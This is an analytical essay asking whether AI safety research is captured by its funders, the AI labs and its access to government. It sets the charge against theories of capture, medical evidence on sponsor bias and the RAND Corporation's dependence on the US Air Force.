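# Is AI safety research captured by its funders, the AI companies and its access to government? The charge compared with RAND and the Air Force

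## What the capture charge claims

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some critics call the field captured, meaning that its researchers reach their conclusions because of who pays them, employs them and finds them posts in government. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) brought a charge of this kind against the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI models. The forum had published an open letter setting out conditions for outside evaluators' work inside AI companies, including that the companies use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman answered that many of the forum's members developed with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation and gives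 great weight to the risk of human extinction. He added that the same people repeatedly take roles at evaluators, funders and AI companies. His example was Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, who has been a policy adviser at OpenAI and the AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

Critics made a similar accusation two generations earlier against the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. RAND began in 1946 as an Army Air Forces project at the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit in 1948. During the 1950s its economists, mathematicians and political scientists developed much of the American theory of nuclear war, including which targets to threaten and how to protect bombers against a surprise attack.

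RAND's main client was the US Air Force, which became a separate service in 1947. The Air Force operated the long-range bombers that carried most American nuclear weapons in those years, and it competed with the Army and the Navy for the defence budget. According to the critics, RAND's strategists recommended what the Air Force already wanted to buy.

AI safety research has no central institution. It includes engineers who study how to make models behave as their developers intend, policy analysts at think tanks, and outside evaluators. One such evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded in 2022. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR gives AI systems long, difficult tasks, such as finding security holes in software and acquiring resources,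 to find out what they can do without a person directing each step.

The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

The frontier labs, which build the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ some safety researchers, give outside evaluators access to their models, and sell the products whose dangers the research concerns. The Air Force was RAND's customer, whereas a lab can be a researcher's former employer, possible next employer and object of study at the same time.

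### Elite capture, regulatory capture and sponsor dependence

Development economists call it elite capture when powerful people turn public programmes to their own benefit. Bardhan and Mookherjee describe it using welfare weights. Suppose a government acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its citizens' well-being, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where u is a person's well-being and w is how much that person counts. Under elite capture, the rich and powerful have larger weights, whatever the government says its priorities are.

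Economists have measured capture in Uganda, where in the early 1990s the central government gave primary schools a grant per pupil for costs other than wages. Reinikka and Svensson (2004) surveyed the schools and reported in *Local Capture* that they received on average only 13 percent of the money between 1991 and 1995. Local officials took most of the grants, and most schools received nothing.

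The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò applied the term to politics at large in his book *Elite Capture* (2022). He says capture happens when a privileged few turn resources and institutions that could serve many people towards their own narrower ends. Under the interpretation in *Power to the People*, Raven Magazine's review of the book, the few need not intend this. They control the incentives under which other people work, and people can respond to incentives without changing their beliefs. Much of the complaint about AI safety research is about incentives of this kind, since few critics claim that anyone bribes researchers to lie.

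Regulatory capture is narrower and concerns a regulator and the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", but nearly all later writers on capture start from him. Stigler asked why American oil refiners would prefer import quotas to a cash subsidy, and answered that new refiners would enter the business and take a share of the cash. He then hypothesized that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control the entry of rivals. People who suspect the motives behind AI licensing are repeating that argument, often without knowing it.

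Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where railway hauls were long. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he took this pattern as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation, taken from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits.

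Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, wrote a stricter test with this weakness in mind. They ask anyone who alleges capture for three things:

- an account of the public interest that an opponent could in principle show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

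Evidence of a motive or a benefit is not enough to meet this test. Carpenter and Moss show how easily people mistake one kind of evidence for another with an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission regulating the railways would grow more inclined to the railways' view as it aged. Writers on capture have often quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter.

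Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest thing to a proven American case of capture. Stigler had noted that the board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even here, Carpenter and Moss find that proof of the airlines' part in the policy is hard to find. Unlike Uganda's officials, the airlines did not intercept money meant for someone else, but Táíwò's wording is broad enough to cover both.

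Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would gain from scrapping or replacing it. So showing that a lab influenced a safety rule does not show that the rule should be scrapped. The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. No such statute covers much of frontier AI, so the critic has to defend a view of the public interest directly.

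Sponsor dependence means that a research body could not continue in its present form if its sponsor left. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was dependent in this sense in 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy funded it almost entirely, with $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET regulated nobody, and the money went where the donor intended. A spokesperson said that the centre kept complete discretion over its research and recommendations. That may well be true, since a centre can depend on one donor for its budget and still decide what to study and recommend.

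### The five claims

The charge against AI safety research joins all of these ideas. Taken apart, it consists of five claims.

1. Dependence: the researchers rely on a few sponsors for money, jobs or access to models.
2. Interest: those sponsors gain when the researchers reach particular conclusions.
3. Influence: the dependence shapes what the researchers conclude.
4. Access: the conclusions reach policymakers through channels that other people lack.
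5. Harm: the resulting policy serves the sponsors at the public's expense.

Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), opens with an invented story that illustrates dependence, interest and influence. Andy and his sister Ann found an AI company and ask their father to invest. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He fears that a critical report will lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate, so he decides on a favourable one. Readers can be certain of the influence because the story tells them what Andy was thinking. Nobody can know a real evaluator's thoughts in this way, so influence is much harder to establish than dependence or interest. The story doesn't cover access or harm,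 which would require a government to rely on Andy's report and the public to suffer as a result.

The charge against RAND makes parallel claims. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work and wanted a large bomber force. Critics then had to show that the strategists' conclusions followed the Air Force's wishes, that those conclusions reached, through a channel closed to others, the people who set the defence budget, and that the country got a worse or costlier defence as a result.

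Each of the five claims needs separate proof, and the full charge holds only if all of them are true. If a critic thinks each claim is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. That critic should therefore think the full charge is more likely false than true.

Weaker charges can hold even if the full one fails. If critics can show dependence and interest but not influence, there is still a conflict of interest that readers have good reason to want disclosed. If a funder shapes the field's conclusions but gains nothing from them, the field may be lopsided without being corrupt. The field's defenders would still have to answer roughly that charge if they are right about the funder's motives. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns on his investment in Anthropic would go back into his philanthropic work, and an Open Philanthropy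 spokesperson, Mike Levine, called the idea that money motivated the group "misguided". Privileged access can also be objectionable in a democracy even when the advice is sound.

None of the five claims is about intent, so all of them could be true of a donor who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe, hired people who shared the fear and happened to own shares in a company that profited from the resulting rules. Táíwò's definition would count that as elite capture, but Carpenter and Moss would call it regulatory capture only if someone showed that the donor or the company had set out to move policy away from the public interest.

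### Who makes the charge

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". The critics say the labs gain because Congress spends the little time it has for technology on hypothetical systems and leaves present products alone. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, retold the Politico story for Fortune's readers as one of Silicon Valley organising to sway officials from within. Lazzaro assumed commercial self-interest,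 which is one of the claims in dispute.

Opponents of regulation start from Stigler's point about entry. They suspect that the labs want safety rules because a company with billions of dollars can afford a licence and a start-up cannot. Kevin Bass (2026) made a financial version of the argument in September 2026, when he accused METR of depending on the rise of Anthropic's shares and said that the same money was selling both the problem and the solution. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without verifying it. Carpenter and Moss noticed in older disputes that people who allege capture casually often want the regulation abolished, when the evidence would at most support reforming it, and the same could happen in this dispute.

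People inside AI safety have worries of their own, though these seldom extend to all five claims. The Evaluator Forum, for example, has called for meaningful independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre which also hosts lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure somewhat understates the problem, arguing that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dependence on one large donor raises a similar worry, since that donor could close many projects at once by changing its mind. Insiders who voice these fears mostly accept that the danger from AI is real and worry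 that researchers will go easy on the labs.

The critics who care about present harms and the opponents of regulation therefore attribute opposite interests to the same people. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the first group alleges corrosive capture, in which an industry gets weaker rules than the public needs, and the second alleges capture by entry barriers, in which it gets rules that keep rivals out. A single company could want both, such as a licence requirement for powerful new models and no liability for biased old ones. Raji made both complaints in the same article, warning that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". But the two complaints need separate evidence. Levine argued that rules on frontier models would burden rich labs most and so help smaller firms. If he is right, rich labs have no motive to seek those rules as entry barriers, but the theory of distraction could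 still be true. The labs also disagreed with each other about licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to license AI developers, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed the idea because it "looks like picking winners". The claim that safety research serves the labs can therefore be checked only if critics specify which rule and which lab they mean.

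## How a sponsor can shape conclusions, and how much to discount them

Influence, the third of the five claims, can happen in several ways, most of which involve no lying. Each leaves different evidence, so a critic who looks only for threatening letters will miss the influence of a sponsor who had no need to send them.

### Routes of influence and the traces they leave

Pressure is the easiest route to document, because somebody has to make a threat or an offer. A historian can look for letters, dismissals and drafts that changed after a meeting with the sponsor. RAND's disputes with the Air Force left records of this kind. The motive behind a punishment can still be unclear. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the first atomic bombs, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance in 1954. According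 to a 2022 essay in The Point, the reasons included his stand on the hydrogen bomb, his old left-wing acquaintances and the resentment his manner caused.

A sponsor can also select people who already hold the views it likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred researchers are evenly divided over whether a technology is dangerous, and a sponsor funds thirty who think it is and ten who think it isn't. If only the funded researchers can afford to publish, three quarters of the published researchers will report that the technology is dangerous, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything insincere. If a sponsor is selecting in this way, the earlier writings of the researchers it funds should lean further toward its view than those of equally able people it turned down.

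*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the commercial version of this "industrial selection". In its example, pharmaceutical companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and that funding often made those scientists prominent. Prominent scientists edit journals and review other people's papers, so a sponsor's early choices can affect even research it doesn't pay for.

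Choosing which questions to fund works in much the same way. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research linking obesity to a lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Exercise does affect health and asbestos does cause cancer, so checking the individual studies would find nothing wrong. The influence is visible only in the mix of topics, when a field has many papers on one cause and few on another. Deborah Raji complains that talk of extinction draws lawmakers away from biased and misleading AI products. Her complaint is about the choice of questions, so showing that the research on extinction is careful would not refute it.

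Sponsors sometimes also control data and publication. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, report that agreements in which industry sponsors restrict academic authors' independence are common in clinical research. Outsiders can look for evidence of this control in the contracts and in the gap between the studies researchers began and the ones they published. Public registries of clinical trials help reveal that gap in medicine, but technology journals typically don't require registration.

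Self-censorship leaves the least evidence. In Bak-Coleman's invented story, Andy decides on a favourable report without anyone at the company having to say a word to him. An investigator could compare what people write while they depend on a sponsor with what they write after they leave. But people who leave may have been unusually critical all along, or may have quarrelled with their employer.

Finally, a sponsor and a researcher may agree without either having influenced the other. They may, for example, have read the same books as students and developed the same fears before they met. Researchers accused of capture often say that they held their views before anyone paid them. If true, that is a good answer to the charge that funders pressured them, but not to the charge that funders selected them because they already held those views. Under a different funder, the field's mix of opinions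 would change if selection were at work, but would stay the same if shared background explained everything.

### When the company owns the data

Bak-Coleman and his co-authors argue that technology companies have means of influence that most industries lack, because the companies generate and hold the data on what their products do. They compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. The article is a perspective piece by the same critic who accused the AI Evaluator Forum, and most of its cases come from social media, especially Meta. It can therefore show that these means of influence exist, but not how often companies use them.

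The simplest way for a sponsor to shape conclusions is to withhold research. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality devices. They said Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

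A company can also publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that failed, and they think the company had probably tried other interventions. To check that suspicion, an outsider would need a list of the company's unpublished experiments.

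Companies that let outside researchers in can choose whom to admit and what to show them. Meta worked with academics on a study of its platforms' effects during the 2020 American election. The two academic leaders had existing ties to Meta and could recruit only people who had taken part in its earlier data-sharing programme, Social Science One. Meta also had to approve every experimental design. The observer whom the project appointed to oversee its independence called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study Meta took 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content, and the first papers did not disclose them, so reviewers could not take them into account.

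The choice of statistical threshold can also affect a study's conclusions. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Meta's researchers used a threshold of 0.1 in a study of benefits to well-being. In the election study, withdrawing from the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers called the result not significant. The correction is good practice, but the objection is that the researchers applied a stricter rule to possible harms than to benefits.

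Access can also make researchers cautious. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who fear losing access will be less willing to publish. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Their evidence on disclosure is weaker. They count more than a thousand people who received research funding or fellowships from Meta, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's money. We can't infer from this gap how many recipients hid a tie, because it compares people with papers and some recipients may have published nothing with the money.

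Frontier labs hold similar advantages over anyone who studies them. They have records of how people use their models and the results of their unpublished tests, and they decide which outsiders may examine a model before its release. A philanthropist who funds AI safety research has none of these advantages, and so can shape conclusions mainly by choosing which people and questions to fund.

### The genetic fallacy

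Defenders of AI safety research can reply that none of this makes its conclusions wrong. Inferring that a claim is false because of its source is the genetic fallacy. If an AI model can find security holes without help, it can do so no matter who paid for the test. On this view, critics should stop asking about salaries and examine the arguments.

The defenders are right that a claim's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, but most readers can't fully examine the arguments. They have no access to the unreleased model and can't reconstruct an expert's judgement about what AI will do in ten years, so they have to take the conclusion partly on trust. The analyst's report is then evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the analyst would have been to write it if the conclusion were false. A motive can change that likelihood. Origins therefore matter a great deal for a forecast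 and least for a mathematical proof, which a reader can check line by line.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the discount. All the probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose a reader begins with a belief of 0.5 that a technology poses a serious danger. An independent analyst reports "serious danger" with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. After reading that report, the reader's belief should be:

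(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose the analyst is captured by a sponsor who gains from alarm. This analyst reports "serious danger" with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.65 if it isn't:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ 0.59

The captured analyst's report still raises the reader's belief, though by much less. Even an analyst who reported danger whatever the facts would leave the belief at 0.5. A critic who treats a sponsored warning as evidence that there is no danger has gone beyond discounting the warning and committed the genetic fallacy.

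If the captured analyst reports "no serious danger", the reader's belief in the danger should fall to 0.125, compared with 0.2 if the independent analyst reports the same thing. The captured analyst's finding counts for more because that analyst had a reason to write the opposite and would rarely report safety if the danger were real. But the finding has to hurt the sponsor's interests. A sponsor may happily allow a small admission that makes everything else it pays for more believable.

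Readers also need to know which conclusion the sponsor wants. Suppose the sponsor gains from reassurance instead, and its analyst reports "serious danger" with probability 0.35 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. A warning from this analyst should raise the reader's belief in the danger to 0.875. The same warning from a researcher paid by a lab could therefore justify a belief of 0.59 or 0.875, depending on whether labs profit from fear or from reassurance. A reader who finds the two equally likely should end at 0.65. Critics of AI safety research disagree about which of the two labs profit from, and nobody can calculate the right discount until they settle that.

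### Why ten reports may be worth one

Agreement among a field's researchers is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. If ten captured analysts all report danger and each errs independently, the reader's belief should rise to about 0.98. If all ten take their conclusion from one source, such as the sponsor's view, the last nine reports add nothing and the belief should stay at 0.59. Real cases lie somewhere in between. Social Science One shows how researchers can come to share an error. Its data omitted nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified, and nobody discovered this until researchers had written several papers. Agreement among those papers could not have exposed the omission, even though they had different authors, because they relied on the same data.

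Control over publication can do more damage than a biased analyst. Suppose a sponsor commissions studies from ten independent analysts and, if any report danger, releases just one of those. Using the earlier probabilities for an independent analyst, the chance that at least one of the ten reports danger is almost 1 if the danger is real and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if it isn't. So the sponsor will nearly always have a warning to release, whether or not the danger is real. A reader who knows about the other nine studies should raise their belief only from 0.5 to 0.53, whereas one who doesn't will raise it to 0.8. An inquiry into the integrity of the analyst who wrote the published report wouldn't reveal the problem, because that analyst did honest work.

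### What medical researchers have measured

Drug trials offer the best evidence on how much real sponsors influence results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, this is because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to compare.

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They collected 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials in total, that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They then calculated risk ratios, which divide how often something happened in industry-sponsored studies by how often it happened in the rest, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

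| Outcome in industry-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
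| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results, which suggests that some of the influence occurs during writing.

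The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard checklists miss whatever produces the favourable results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of the question and the design of the study among the ways a sponsor can influence an outcome. A reader of AI evaluations should therefore not assume that a careful method rules out a sponsor's influence.

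Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low and the evidence on harms as very low. Sponsors also weren't assigned to trials at random. Companies may pay for trials of products that they already have good reason to think will work, which could explain some of the difference.

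Later figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successful treatments more often than failed ones, so a sample of the most cited trials will overstate how often results favour sponsors. Only five of the 409 trials were recorded as sharing their data.

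The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 offers a rough comparison for the invented analysts. With a prior of 0.5, the captured analyst reports danger in 80 percent of cases and the independent one in 50 percent. That is a ratio of 1.6, so the example assumes a stronger tilt than the average in drug trials. An analyst who reported danger with probability 0.88 if it were real and 0.39 if it weren't would match the Cochrane ratio, and their warning would raise a reader's belief from 0.5 to about 0.69. Other pairs of probabilities would also match it, because the review measures how often sponsored studies are favourable, not how often they are wrong.

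### Military money and American physics

Historians have tried to answer a similar question about physics, with much less to compare. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020), a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes its main figures from the historian Paul Forman. American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold over about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 percent of academic physics funding in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. These figures include the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex. The share rose even though Congress had created a civilian sponsor, the National Science Foundation, in 1950.

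In his 1987 article *Behind quantum electronics*, Forman argued that this money changed the content of the science as well as its institutions. Stuart Leslie developed the argument in a 1993 book about MIT and Stanford. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, summarises the reply by two other historians, Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger. They accepted that Leslie had shown how both universities grew on Cold War money, but said he had not shown how the money led research away from its "true" or "natural" path. In their view, the military paid generously for work that was already under way.

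Kevles writes in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished and diversified under military patronage, with growth in high-energy particle physics as well as in fields closer to defence, such as microelectronics. The essay in The Point partly supports him, since it describes a Pentagon willing to pay for physicists' own projects with no obvious military use. But a sponsor that tolerates many kinds of research can still make some grow faster than others, so the variety Kevles describes doesn't refute Forman.

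The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about what physicists would have done with other money. To find out, a historian would need a comparable group of American physicists whom the military did not pay, but hardly any existed because 98 percent of the funds came from defence-related agencies. Kevles and Geiger can fairly say that nobody has shown what course physics would have taken without military funding, but without a comparison group they cannot show that it would have taken the same one.

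A change in the sponsor's terms can partly make up for the missing comparison group. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield pushed through an amendment that barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. According to The Point, military-sponsored research then moved strongly towards applied science but did not shrink overall. This is evidence that funding terms affect what gets studied, but it isn't a clean test, because the Pentagon had been disappointed by the returns on its research and was already planning to concentrate on military applications.

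For RAND, the nearest substitute for the missing comparison group is the strategists whom the Army and the Navy supported, since they studied the same war for sponsors with different interests. For AI safety, it would be equally skilled researchers who study the same dangers but are funded by neither the labs nor the field's main philanthropists. Studies that sort AI research by funder are attempts at part of that comparison.

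## RAND and the Air Force: what the record shows

### From Douglas Aircraft to an independent corporation

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep his civilian scientists when the war ended. According to Prasad and Schneider, in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, some of them had made the bombing of Japan more efficient by proposing to strip the armour from B-29 bombers, which Army Air Forces doctrine opposed; more bombers came home because Japanese defences could not keep up with the lighter planes. In late 1945 Arnold arranged for Douglas Aircraft to house a permanent group of such scientists, with $10 million in unspent war funds. Friedman (1963), in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, an investigation for The Atlantic, says Arnold signed the contract without taking bids or getting the approval of Congress.

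Under an Air Force regulation, Project RAND was to give independent, objective advice and also to help the service form and carry out its plans. Friedman traces RAND's later quarrels with the Air Force to the contradiction between these two duties.

RAND's home at Douglas soon caused a conflict of interest, because Douglas sold aircraft to the Air Force while RAND advised the Air Force on which kinds to prefer. To calm the other manufacturers, Franklin Collbohm, the Douglas engineer who ran the project, set up an advisory council on which the president of Douglas sat beside executives of North American Aviation, Boeing and Northrop. This let the rival companies see RAND's work, but it left the aircraft industry supervising the Air Force's adviser. Hounshell reports that by 1948 the managers at Douglas had decided the connection was hurting their chances of winning Air Force contracts. RAND's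 researchers were also uncomfortable in a company organised around products.

The Ford Foundation made the separation possible with a $500,000 loan, which later became a $1 million grant, and a promise to back RAND's borrowing from commercial lenders. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who was then planning the foundation's programme, became the first chairman of RAND's trustees. Collbohm later told a House subcommittee that RAND had to be completely independent to survive, because otherwise nobody would think it objective, "whether or not it was".

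### The Air Force's share of the money

According to Friedman, RAND's income grew from about $3.5 million in 1948 to about $20 million in 1962. The Air Force supplied most of it throughout that period, though published figures for its share differ.

| Period | Air Force share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's start | 95% | Outside funding | Prasad and Schneider |
| Early years | 100% | Earnings | Friedman |
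| 1950s | 56% (other sponsors 7%) | RAND's work | Prasad and Schneider |
| 1959 | 68% | Outside funding | Prasad and Schneider |
| The few years before 1963 | More than 80% | Earnings | Friedman |

The 56 percent figure understates RAND's dependence on the Air Force. Sponsored work made up 63 percent of the total, and the Air Force paid for about 89 percent of that (56/63). The remaining 37 percent was research RAND chose for itself, but it paid for much of it with profits from its Air Force contracts.

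The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If both are right and measure the same thing, the Air Force's share must have risen after 1959, when RAND was looking for other clients. But "earnings" and "outside funding" may include different items. On either figure, the Air Force provided more than two thirds of the money. The main funder could differ for individual departments. During the Korean War, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physicists.

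A 2008 RAND monograph describes the organisation's staff in the 1950s as advisers with a single client. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, became chairman of RAND's trustees after Gaither died in 1961. In an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), he recalled pleading with the Pentagon for extra money to build a reserve that could run RAND for a year without government funds. He thought that a group of very bright people would sooner or later offend the military or some other part of the government. RAND clearly met the definition of sponsor dependence, so the first of the five claims holds for it.

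### What the critics said about sponsorship

Much of the hostility to RAND had little to do with who paid it. The British strategist Alastair Buchan (1969) wrote in *Paper games*, a Spectator article, that liberals on both sides of the Atlantic imagined "intellectually corrupt men" at RAND working with slide rules on new ways to fight wars. He thought the image was partly true, because somebody has to think hard about the problems of fighting a nuclear war. A strategist paid by a university could have attracted the same complaint.

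Friedman thought that until the mid-1950s RAND had done a competent and sometimes spectacular job of giving the Air Force ideas for new weapons and strategic rationalisations for weapons it was already asking Congress to fund. He also listed RAND's trustees, who in 1963 included senior executives of Westinghouse, Standard Oil of New Jersey, Monsanto and Hewlett-Packard and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He argued that the military, the universities and the companies behind RAND shared a view of America's role in the world and naturally came to believe that multibillion-dollar arms budgets were necessary.

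Friedman credited RAND's researchers with "remarkable objectivity and independence", and he thought their stubbornness was the source of their greatest influence. But he complained that their independence rarely produced a view of the Cold War that differed in kind from the Air Force's. He supported this with Collbohm's testimony that any new work should "mesh in with our ongoing program, which is primarily the Air Force program". The testimony is weaker evidence than Friedman takes it to be, because it shows that Collbohm turned away projects that didn't fit, but not what his researchers thought of the Soviet Union.

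Friedman also reported that RAND's contract required a group of Air Force officers to formally approve its work, and that this became an obstacle as the research began to conflict with the service's outlook. In a briefing in about 1955, RAND described a milder role for the group, which was to keep General Nathan Twining informed about the research and advise him on Air Force policy towards RAND. The group met RAND's staff twice a year. Stanton could not recall the Air Force ever refusing a study that RAND proposed. But he also said the two sides generally discussed a study before RAND began it, so RAND may have dropped some ideas before anyone had to refuse them.

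The Air Force influenced what RAND studied. In the early 1950s it asked for research on logistics, the business of supplying and maintaining its forces. RAND had almost no competence in the subject and recommended that somebody else do the work, but the Air Force insisted, and RAND set up a logistics programme. In the same period, agencies of the Air Staff, the service's headquarters, sent RAND lists of long-range problems they thought suitable for it. RAND was already studying or planning to study most of them. It presented this overlap as proof that it understood what the Air Force needed, but the overlap would also exist if RAND had simply absorbed its sponsor's wishes, so it can't show whether the Air Force set the agenda.

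### Paxson's cheap bombers

Friedman's claim that RAND supplied rationalisations fits badly with RAND's first large study, an analysis of how the Air Force should bomb the Soviet Union. A team led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson finished it just after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. They used systems analysis, a method RAND developed for comparing whole combinations of equipment and tactics by cost and effect. They calculated results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike.

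A RAND study recommended a very large number of cheap, mass-produced bombers of Second World War type, carrying atomic bombs. Almost all Air Force officers were pilots, and they wanted an aircraft that far outperformed existing ones. Hounshell quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan as saying that they "hated the study".

The officers had a better reason to reject it than their taste in aircraft, because Paxson's team had ignored how little material the United States had for making atomic bombs. An example with invented numbers shows why the shortage matters. Suppose a cheap bomber costs 1 unit and has a 50 percent chance of reaching its target, while an advanced bomber costs 4 units and has a 90 percent chance. Each carries one bomb, and the budget is 400 units.

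| | Cheap bombers | Advanced bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft bought | 400 | 100 |
| Bombs delivered if bombs are plentiful | 200 | 90 |
| Bombs delivered if only 50 bombs exist | 25 | 45 |

The cheap aircraft deliver more than twice as many bombs as the advanced bomber when bombs are plentiful, but the advanced bomber is better when there are only 50, because every aircraft shot down wastes a scarce bomb. RAND's researchers came to call this kind of difficulty the "specification problem", meaning that analysts can calculate the best answer to the wrong question.

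The study is still good evidence against one form of the capture charge. An analyst who wanted to please the Air Force would not have recommended old-fashioned aircraft to a service run by pilots. But Paxson's recommendation did not threaten the Air Force's mission or budget. Although he disagreed with the Air Force about which bombers to buy, he accepted that the country should prepare to destroy Soviet targets from the air, and he recommended buying a huge number of bombers to do it.

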